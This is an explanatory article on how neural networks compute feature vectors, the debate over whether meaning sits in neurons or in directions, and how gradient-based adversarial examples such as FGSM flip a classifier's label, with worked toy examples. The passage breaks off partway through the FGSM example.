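# Feature vectors inside neural networks and how adversaries exploit them

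## What is a feature vector, and how does a network compute one?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. It works in stages called layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list it receives, and the last list yields the answer. The list that a layer computes for an input is that input's feature vector at that layer. These numbers depend on the network's internal settings, called weights. During training, an algorithm, rather than an engineer, adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers on a large set of examples.

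A network's answer depends on the input only through its feature vectors, so someone who can steer the vectors can steer the answer, sometimes with changes to the input that a person would not notice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists cases in which altered images made self-driving cars swerve into the oncoming lane and made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Companies also store feature vectors, called embeddings in this role, to represent documents or faces, for example in a search index. An embedding can contain private information about the document or face it represents.

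### From the input to the last layer

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels enters the network as 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The network computes feature vectors from these numbers. Each number in a feature vector is called an activation, and the unit that computes it is called a neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studies the image classifier InceptionV1, in which every neuron takes a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer. A function called ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero.

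Take a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias, a constant that it adds to the sum, of −0.5. For incoming activations of 0.6 and 0.3 the sum is 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4, and ReLU leaves it alone. For 0.3 and 0.6 the sum is −0.5, and the neuron's activation is 0. For a whole layer at once the rule is

h(l) = ReLU(W(l) h(l−1) + b(l)),

where h(l) is the feature vector at layer l, the matrix W(l) holds one row of weights per neuron, and b(l) holds the biases. ReLU looks like a detail, but without it or some other non-linear step any stack of layers would amount to a single matrix multiplication, and depth would add nothing.

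Language models follow the same scheme, but they keep a separate vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. The model looks up a starting vector for each token. Every layer then updates all the vectors, and most layers also mix information between tokens. The model card for *Kimi K3*, a large Chinese model with downloadable weights, lists a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, 93 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers, so each token in a prompt has 93 feature vectors, one at each layer.

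### The classification head

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, divide an image classifier in two. All the layers up to the last hidden one compute a function h(x), the last feature vector. The classification head then computes Wh(x) + b. Each row of this W is the class vector of one class, w_c for class c. The head multiplies w_c and h number by number and sums the products, which is the dot product of the two vectors, and adds the bias:

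z_c = w_c · h + b_c.

The score z_c is the logit of class c, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. A language model's head works the same way, with one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

### A network small enough to work by hand

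Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, use a family of very small networks in which the true answer is always computable. A hand-made member of that family has four inputs, x1 to x4, each between 0 and 1. Each input is the evidence for one class, and the true class is the one with the largest input. The hidden layer has two neurons and no ReLU:

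h = (x1 − x3, x2 − x4).

The class vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and there are no biases. For the input x = (0.60, 0.50, 0.05, 0.05) the feature vector is h = (0.60 − 0.05, 0.50 − 0.05) = (0.55, 0.45), and the head computes the following.

| Class | Class vector | Logit (dot product with h) | Probability | Cosine similarity to h | Distance from h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.55 | 38% | 0.77 | 0.64 |
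| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.45 | 35% | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −0.55 | 13% | −0.77 | 1.61 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | −0.45 | 14% | −0.63 | 1.55 |

Class 1 wins, correctly, by a margin of 0.10.

The hidden layer compresses four numbers into two, which loses information. The input (0.55, 0.45, 0, 0) has the same feature vector, so everything computed after the hidden layer is the same for both inputs. Evidence for class 3 also cancels evidence for class 1, since both contribute to the same number. This does little harm as long as few of the input numbers are large at once. Stevinson and colleagues train their versions on sparse inputs, in which many of the numbers are zero, and the networks reach more than 95% accuracy.

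Full-size networks also compute more outputs than their feature vectors have dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues cite ResNet-18, an image classifier that computes 1,000 logits from a feature vector of 512 numbers, and Llama 3 8B, a language model that scores more than 128,000 tokens from a vector of 4,096. In both networks, there are too many class vectors for all of them to be at right angles to one another. Researchers call packing more features than dimensions superposition, and the overlaps it causes are one candidate explanation for why attacks work.

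### Three ways to compare two vectors

The last columns of the table give the straight-line (Euclidean) distance and the cosine similarity between h and each class vector. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from 1 for vectors in the same direction, through 0 for vectors at a right angle, to −1 for vectors in opposite directions. The logits and these two measures rank the four classes in the same order here because every class vector has length 1, but the rankings can differ when the lengths do. Doubling h doubles every logit and leaves every angle unchanged, while the distance from h to class vector 1 grows from 0.64 to 0.91.

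When vectors are scaled to length 1, cosine and distance give the same ranking, because the squared distance between two vectors equals 2 minus twice their cosine. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) therefore rejects the common advice that cosine suits high-dimensional data better, calling it a myth.

A more serious concern is that the angles may not mean anything. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows analytically that the cosine between two learned embeddings can be arbitrary in some linear models. For example, the feature vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at a right angle, with cosine 0. If we multiply the first number of every feature vector by ten and divide the first number of every class vector by ten, all logits and predictions stay the same, but the two feature vectors become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with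 cosine 0.98. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) accepts the problem but limits it to models that learn by dot products and then have their embeddings compared by angle. Embeddings properly constrained to length 1 avoid it. Most classification heads use plain dot products, so angles between their feature vectors should be interpreted with some care.

### How training shapes the vectors

Training uses a number called the loss to measure how wrong the network is. For classifiers, this is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. In the toy example, the network gives the correct class, class 1, a probability of 38%, so the loss is 0.96. An algorithm works out how a small change to each weight would alter the loss, moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with other examples.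 Training adjusts the head and the earlier layers together, so the feature vectors move towards positions where the head can best separate them.

The loss stays above zero even when the network labels every training example correctly, because no class ever gets a probability of exactly 100%. Papyan and colleagues studied what happens when training continues past that point. They trained 480 networks, using three standard designs and seven image datasets, and recorded the last feature vectors during training. The vectors of each class moved closer to their average, the class mean. Measured from the average of all the feature vectors, the class means approached equal lengths, and the angles between them became nearly equal and as wide as possible. The class vectors in the head came to line up with the class means. In effect, the head chose the class whose mean was nearest to the feature vector.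 Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse.

With C classes, the cosine between any two class means tends to −1/(C − 1). For four classes this is −1/3, the cosine between the directions from a regular tetrahedron's centre to any two of its corners. Because that arrangement needs three dimensions and the toy network has two, the cosines between the network's class vectors are 0 or −1 instead.

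The collapse is only limited evidence that a network is safe from adversaries. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) explains that the class means come from the training data, and a new image's feature vector need not be close to any of them. Papyan and colleagues found that networks became more resistant to adversarial changes during the collapse, but they were comparing them with the same networks earlier in training.

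### A network of vectors

A representation is the whole learned scheme, in which weights connect the vectors of one layer to those of the next. Olah and colleagues traced these connections in InceptionV1, where early layers respond to edges and curves and later ones to wheels or floppy ears. A neuron for a large curve gets strong positive weights from neurons for smaller curves in earlier layers, and those weights are arranged in the shape of the curve. Some newer models add connections that span more layers. In Kimi K3, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), the layers form eight blocks, and a layer can use stored summaries of earlier blocks and the input embedding as well as the vector just before it.

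Feature vectors within a layer are related geometrically. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes a representation by the dot products between the feature vectors of every pair of inputs. This makes it possible to compare networks whose individual neurons have nothing in common. For each input, researchers can list its nearest neighbours in network A and in network B and count the overlap. Among 78 vision models, the overlap was greater between the more capable ones. The paper found a similar pattern between language and vision models using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the pictures. The paper concludes that networks are converging on a shared model of reality.

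Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) narrow that conclusion in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Several common similarity scores rise with the number of entries in the vectors, even for unrelated networks, and picking the best match among many pairs of layers raises them further. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the pairing between the two networks' inputs, recorded the scores that chance alone produces, and counted only the similarity above that level. Most of the growth in overall similarity vanished. The networks still matched in which inputs lie near each other, but not in how near they lie. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the surviving and vanishing measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast remains hard to interpret. Shared neighbourhoods are the safer finding, and they bear on transfer,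 the success of an attack built on one network when used on another.

### What an attacker may change, and what an attacker knows

An attack on an input only counts if the right answer stays the same. If someone repaints a stop sign as a speed limit sign, a network that reads it as a speed limit sign is correct. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε, which caps the size of the change δ that turns x into x + δ, as measured by a norm. The L2 norm is the length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L-infinity norm is the largest entry of δ, ignoring signs. Adding 0.05 to each of the four toy inputs is a change of 0.05 in L-infinity and 0.10 in L2, while adding 0.10 to just one input is a change of 0.10 in both.

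The choice of norm matters more as inputs grow. Stevinson and colleagues test small photographs with an L-infinity budget of 2/255, which is two steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a photograph by that amount gives a change with an L2 length of 0.43. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the same budget allows an L2 length of about 3. For photographs, a small budget is an imperfect stand-in for the requirement that a person would still give the same label. For the toy network, we can calculate which budgets preserve the true class. Its two largest inputs are 0.60 and 0.50, so class 1 remains the true class under any L-infinity budget below 0.05.

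Attackers also differ in what they know. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define a white-box attacker as one with complete access to the model, including its weights, and a black-box attacker as one who can only observe its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues assume that the white-box attacker also has the training data and knows about any defences. Their black-box attacker typically has query access, meaning they can submit inputs and receive labels or confidence scores, as a customer of an online service might. They place gray-box attackers between the two, such as one who knows how a system computes its feature vectors but not how it uses them.

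Full knowledge is a strong assumption, and Vassilev and colleagues justify it mainly as a test against the worst case. The assumption already partly holds for some of the largest models. Raschka records in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3 online in July 2026 and those of its successor, K3.1 Pro, in November. Anyone with enough hardware can compute every feature vector in either model.

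An adversary may want to move, imitate or read a feature vector. Moving it means changing it so that the head gives the input a wrong label. Imitating means giving one input the feature vector of a different, chosen input. Both can cause what Vassilev and colleagues call an integrity violation, in which the system produces outputs that suit the attacker. Reading means recovering the input photograph or text from the vector, which breaches privacy even if every label is correct.

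## Does meaning sit in single neurons or in directions?

A researcher can study what a feature vector encodes by looking for whatever makes each neuron active, or by looking at directions in the layer's activation space. A direction v is a list of weights, one per neuron, and the dot product φ(x) · v measures how far the feature vector of input x extends along it. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. For the toy network's feature vector (0.55, 0.45), the first neuron gives 0.55, while the direction (0.6, 0.8), which mixes both neurons, gives 0.69.

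### The random-direction experiment

Researchers used to interpret a neuron by collecting the images that excited it most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested whether neurons deserve this special treatment. They took a set I of images that the network had not seen in training. For neuron i, they looked for the images that came closest to

x′ = argmax over x in I of φ(x) · e_i,

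where argmax picks the x with the largest value and e_i is the direction with a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. They then put a random direction v in place of e_i:

x′ = argmax over x in I of φ(x) · v.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom. The top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet, a much larger classifier of photographs, gave the same impression, with coherent rows of images for neurons and for random directions alike. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the space as a whole, rather than the individual neuron, seems to hold the information. (The second half of their paper introduced adversarial examples.)

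The researchers judged coherence by eye, and this test is easier to pass than it looks. The images that score highest along a given direction all lie at one edge of the cloud of feature vectors. If the layer places similar images close together, those images will tend to resemble one another whichever direction the researchers pick. A coherent set of top-scoring images therefore does not establish that the direction stands for one thing, and it gives no information about images that score only moderately along it.

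### Rotating a layer

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced inspection by eye with a count. They studied convolutional neurons, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, so each neuron's activations map where it responds. They assembled a large set of images with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly marked pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they compared the regions with the top 0.5% of its activations to the regions that carried each label. The score is the area the two sets of regions share, divided by the total area they cover together. If a neuron picks out 100 pixels, lamps fill 100 pixels, and 20 pixels are in both, the score is 20/180, or 0.11. A neuron that scored above 0.04 for a concept counted as a detector for it, and the layer's total was the number of different concepts with a detector.

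Bau and colleagues then rotated the feature vectors of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which has 256 neurons, by a random rotation Q. A rotation replaces every axis but preserves all lengths and angles. Later layers can undo it by applying the inverse rotation first, so the rotated network produces exactly the same outputs as the original. Yet its axes detected 80% fewer concepts. Partial rotations did less damage. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both networks it covers.

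The detector count has its own bias, because a rotated axis may respond to a coherent concept that the image set doesn't label. Even so, the result contradicts the claim that neurons are no more interpretable than random directions, at least for these layers. It doesn't contradict the other half of Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion. The rotated network loses most of its detectors but none of its accuracy, so its information evidently does not have to line up with individual neurons.

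*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why neurons should be special in some layers and not in others. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes different from all other directions, so training may align features with them. The paper calls such axes a privileged basis. Word embeddings have none, because later weights can compensate for any reversible change of axes, just as the class vectors could compensate for the rescaling that altered cosine similarities.

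A privileged basis allows features to align with single neurons but does not guarantee it. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes this as a common finding. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, an image classifier. One neuron in its second-to-last layer responded strongly to lipstick and to wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds.

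### The linear representation hypothesis

If neurons are unreliable units, directions are the obvious replacement. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a feature vector is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

h(x) ≈ a_1(x) v_1 + a_2(x) v_2 + … + a_M(x) v_M.

Here v_j is the direction of feature j, such as "is in French", and a_j(x) is the strength of that feature in input x. The strengths can depend on the input in complicated ways, and only the last step, from strengths to feature vector, has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues argue that this format suits neural networks because most of their computation consists of weighted sums. A neuron in the next layer can respond to feature j if its weights point along v_j.

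The oldest evidence comes from word embeddings. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, answered questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" by computing

y = x_b − x_a + x_c

from the words' embeddings and choosing the word whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to y. "King" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector very close to "queen". Of 8,000 grammatical questions, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", the best embeddings answered 39.6% correctly, where guessing would get a small fraction of one percent. The method works because the step from "good" to "better" is nearly the same vector as the step from "rough" to "rougher".

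This regularity does not always hold. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a later set of word embeddings, scored 75% on one analogy test and below 30% on a larger one. It also describes an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who found linear relations in two language models between things that often appear together in the training text, such as countries and capitals, but not between rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives.

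Linear probes provide a second kind of evidence. A linear probe is a small classifier that computes w · h + b from a feature vector h. A researcher labels many inputs with some property, trains w and b to predict the label while keeping the network fixed, and tests the probe on new inputs. Lee and colleagues describe how Nanda and colleagues probed a small model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The vectors contained the information needed to work out a piece's colour, but not in a linear form. Since the players alternate, colour depends on the combination of whose piece it is and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of those two facts gives the colour.

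### More features than dimensions

The formula also covers superposition, in which a network packs more features than dimensions into overlapping directions, because M may exceed the number of entries in h. Stevinson and colleagues also require, as part of the definition, that some decoder can still approximately recover the strength of each feature.

The cost appears when a later layer measures feature j by taking the dot product of h with v_j. Substituting the weighted sum for h gives

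v_j · h = v_j · (sum over all i of a_i v_i) = sum over all i of a_i (v_j · v_i).

If every direction has length 1, the term with i = j is just a_j. Separating it from the rest leaves

v_j · h = a_j + sum over i ≠ j of a_i (v_j · v_i).

The second part is interference, the false signal that other features add to the reading of feature j. Each contributes its strength times the cosine of the angle between its direction and v_j, so a feature at right angles to v_j contributes nothing.

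Elhage and colleagues showed that networks learn this arrangement under the right conditions. They trained a small network to compress five features into two neurons and reconstruct all five, with a bias and a ReLU at the output. When the features were active on every input, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was active on only about 5% of inputs and all were equally important, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a regular pentagon.

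The pentagon is small enough to check by hand. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31, and directions two steps apart have a cosine of −0.81. With an output bias of −0.31, the readings are as follows.

| Feature | Angle | Reading with only feature 1 active | After bias and ReLU | Reading with features 1 and 3 active | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
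| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the bias and the ReLU remove every false reading. Trained networks make their vectors slightly longer to compensate for what the bias subtracts from the true reading. When features 1 and 3 are both active, neither appears in the output, but feature 2 does, even though it is absent from the input.

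Sparsity makes this failure rare. If each of the five features is independently active on 5% of inputs, two or more are active together on about 2% of inputs. If each were active on 50%, two or more would be active together on 81%, which is too often for the pentagon to be useful.

High dimension also limits interference between features. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. If 100 other features are active at strength 1, their contributions partly cancel, and the total interference is typically about √(100/4096), or 0.16. With 2,000 active features it would be about 0.70, nearly as large as the signal. These estimates assume that features occur in ordinary combinations, but an attacker can choose an unusual combination whose contributions add up.

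A feature can also be read along a direction other than its own. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which features add up along directions, from linear accessibility, in which some probe vector can recover each feature. Take the feature directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. The probe vector (1, −0.75) is at a right angle to the second direction and has a dot product of 1 with the first, so it measures the first feature without interference from the second. When there are more features than dimensions, no set of linear probes can recover every feature without interference for every combination of strengths. The network depends on sparsity and non-linear steps to keep the remaining interference harmless.

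### How a sparse autoencoder looks for the directions

Probes require a researcher to guess a feature in advance and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder searches for directions without labels. It is a separate two-layer network that learns to rebuild another network's feature vectors from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them each time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained such autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial language model of the company Anthropic. The first layer, the encoder, computes a strength for each dictionary entry i from a feature vector h:

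f_i = ReLU(u_i · h + c_i).

The second layer, the decoder, adds up the directions in proportion to those strengths:

ĥ = b + sum over i of f_i v_i.

Training adjusts the encoder weights u_i, the directions v_i and the biases c_i and b to make the following loss small, on average over many tokens:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sum over i of f_i ‖v_i‖).

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises active entries. Without the second part, the autoencoder could spread each feature vector over thousands of entries with no particular meaning. The factor ‖v_i‖ is the length of the direction. Without it, the autoencoder could halve the second penalty and keep the same reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. λ sets the relative weight of the two parts.

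Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, on vectors from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the vectors. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

Many of the active entries had recognisable subjects. The best-known one responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text.

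### Does the network use what a researcher finds?

Suppose the third number in a three-number feature vector indicates whether a photograph was taken indoors, and every class vector in the classification head has a 0 in third place. A probe on this layer can detect "indoors" with perfect accuracy, but the third number doesn't affect any logit. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish between forming a representation and using it, and a successful probe is evidence only that the representation has formed.

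Researchers usually respond by intervening. They change the strength of one feature inside the network, let the remaining layers run, and watch the output. To clamp feature j at a chosen value s, they add (s − a_j) v_j to the feature vector, which leaves the other terms of the sum unchanged. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. The change would have had no effect if the remaining layers did not depend on that feature's direction.

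But ten times the maximum is far outside anything the model meets in normal operation, and such a strong push can show what a direction can cause without showing its ordinary role. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online critique, adds that Anthropic's own automated rating classes the typical text that activates the bridge feature as irrelevant to the bridge, so the name fits the feature's strongest activations but not its usual ones. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) later called these steering experiments qualitative. The experiments are good evidence that the later layers respond to the direction, but weaker evidence that "Golden Gate Bridge" describes what it normally contributes.

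### Features that do not fit on a line

Some features need more than one direction to represent them. Lee and colleagues list experiments in which language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, and numbers in a spiral. On a circle of radius 1, the days of the week are about 51° apart. Tuesday and Sunday both have a value of 0.62 along the direction that points at Monday, so that direction alone can't distinguish them. A second direction at a right angle to the first can.

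The standard reply to the problem of circular features is to allow a feature two directions, each with its own strength. A circle lies in a plane, so the weighted sum still works. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, mention this generalisation when they set out the formula. But a hypothesis that allows each feature as many dimensions as it needs rules out very little.

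Researchers now distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some features are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for current language models, but accepts that directions approximate many features well enough to be useful. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as a feature the claim didn't cover. They propose testing one claim at a time, for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset, and specifying whether the claim is about how the feature is formed or how it is used. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly describes the hypothesis as "not one hypothesis but a family".

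A gap between theory and experiment supports this caution. The mathematical arguments for linear features mostly concern a model's last layer, just before the logits, but probes and interventions tend to work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. They also show that the field has kept growing despite it, counting 11 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis.

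### Same data, different dictionaries

Autoencoders trained on the same vectors can find different feature directions, which suggests that a network does not have a single set of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each entry in one autoencoder's dictionary with an entry in the other's to maximise the average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and its decoder vectors had a cosine of at least 0.7. The share of entries that met this threshold was 42% for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared entries had clear interpretations, so a single training run misses features that a person would recognise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful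 way to divide up the space but should not be treated as a complete list of what the network uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more reassuring account in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of 16,384 entries, and the researchers measured how often each entry in one dictionary had a close match in the others. The average was about 75%. Most entries reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. The unstable entries were active less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing unstable entries worsened the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity.

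The unstable entries also spanned similar regions of the space in each run. Two autoencoders can learn the same plane but represent it with different pairs of axes. This would be expected for circular features, which have no natural axes.

The two results are less opposed than they seem. Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller model and a more lenient matching method, which ignores the encoder and lets several entries share a partner, although stricter one-to-one matching barely changed their results. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow, and their Llama dictionary had about 131,000 entries. The unstable entries also span regions with around 60% of the layer's dimensions, so two of these regions would overlap a good deal by chance. It remains unclear how much of the disagreement in a large model is a harmless choice of axes.

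### Neurons again

Doubts about learned dictionaries have revived interest in neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as when "The parents" is followed by "are" rather than "is". They ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on the choice of verb, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the model's behaviour almost perfectly, comparable to the best results with autoencoder features.

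Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the vectors that come out of a block of neurons after one more matrix multiplication. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations immediately after the non-linear step, where the basis is privileged in Elhage and colleagues' sense, and needed about a hundredth as many units.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for such groups without choosing a task first. They recorded the most influential neurons in the same Llama model on ten million prompts, linked neurons that appeared together unusually often, and divided the resulting network into groups. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On prompts ending in "an", switching off these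 six changed the probability of the model's first choice by 0.42 on average, from a starting average of 0.57. They then switched off nearly all of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, sparing only the six and four others that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts. The probability changed by just 0.08.

This is stronger evidence that the model uses these neurons than a probe or an extreme clamp gives, because it shows that the group is both needed and nearly sufficient, within those layers, on ordinary text. It does not support the idea of one neuron per meaning, because the six are redundant and removing any one of them has almost no effect. Within one layer, a small group of neurons is also a direction, with most of its weights equal to zero.

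Such groups account for a minority of what the model does. A group explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of twelve or more layers on 3.3%. For the remaining prompts, either the search missed the relevant groups or the computation is spread over too many neurons for any small group to capture.

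## How does a small change to an input become a wrong label?

After their experiments with random directions, Szegedy and colleagues asked how far an image must move before a network gives it a different label. For an image x and a wrong label l of their choice, they looked for the change r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

Here f(x + r) is the network's label for the changed image, and the second condition keeps all m pixel values between 0 and 1. The exact minimum is hard to find in a deep network, so they solved an easier problem:

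minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

The second term is the loss for label l, and c sets the penalty on the size of the change. They ran L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, with different values of c to look for a small change that still produced label l.

For every image tested, "Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports a small change that produced a wrong label. On 64 photographs, the average distortion needed to fool AlexNet was 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps. Distortion here is the square root of the mean squared change per pixel value. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in the paper's illustration an ostrich.

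### Attacks, noise and transfer

Szegedy and colleagues then used the MNIST digits to test whether these changes fool other networks and to compare them with random noise. The table shows the errors of three networks on altered training images. The first two have two hidden layers of 100 or 200 neurons each, and the third classifies digits from 400 features that it learned without labels.

| Change to the images | Average distortion | Errors, 100-neuron network | Errors, 200-neuron network | Errors, 400-feature network |
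|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the 100-neuron network | 0.058 | 100% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Attack on the 200-neuron network | 0.065 | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Attack on the 400-feature network | 0.086 | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Attack on a linear classifier | 0.10 | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 0.10 | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 0.30 | 5.0% | 4.3% | 3.1% |

On the 100-neuron network, noise five times as large as the attack causes only 5% errors. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes the digits hardly readable, but accuracy is still 51%.

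Attacks built for one network transfer only partly to others. Szegedy and colleagues split the training images into two halves. Attacks on a network trained on the first half caused 26.2% errors in a differently shaped network trained on the same half, but only 5.9% in a network trained on the other half, where noise of the same size caused 2.4%. They then increased the size of the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, keeping the same direction. The error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still caused less than 3%. The smallest change that fools a network moves the image just past that network's boundary, and the second network's boundary often seems to lie a little further in the same direction.

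### What has to happen in the feature vector

Suppose the logit of the correct class s, w_s · h + b_s, exceeds that of a rival class t by the margin m. If an attack moves the feature vector from h to h + Δh, the biases cancel out of the change, and the rival overtakes the correct class when

(w_t − w_s) · Δh > m.

Only the part of the shift that lies along w_t − w_s affects which of the two classes scores higher, so a feature vector can move a long way at a right angle to that direction without changing their order. A short move along it can be enough to reverse the order.

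An attacker can change only the pixels, so they need to know how each pixel affects this dot product. The gradient of the loss supplies that. If J is the cross-entropy loss for the correct class s and p_c is the probability of class c, its gradient at the last feature vector is

∂J/∂h = sum over c of p_c (w_c − w_s).

This is a weighted sum of the directions from the correct class's vector to each rival's, and the most probable rivals have the largest weights. The attacker's software propagates the gradient back through the network one layer at a time. At each layer it zeroes the entries for neurons that ReLU had switched off and multiplies by the transpose of the layer's weight matrix. The result, ∇ₓJ, has one number per pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the network's weights, but the attacker keeps them fixed and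 changes the input.

### The fast gradient sign method

L-BFGS needs many gradient computations per image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an attack that needs one. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)),

where y is the correct label and the sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the entry is 0). Every pixel value thus moves by the full L-infinity budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss. To aim for a chosen wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

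In the four-input toy network, the input (0.60, 0.50, 0.05, 0.05) has the feature vector (0.55, 0.45), and class 1 leads class 2 by 0.10.

1. The gradient of the loss at the feature vector is (−0.74, 0.21), so the loss rises if the first number falls and the second rises.
2. Since h = (x1 − x3, x2 − x4), the gradient at the input is (−0.74, 0.21, 0.74, −0.21), with signs (−, +, +, −).
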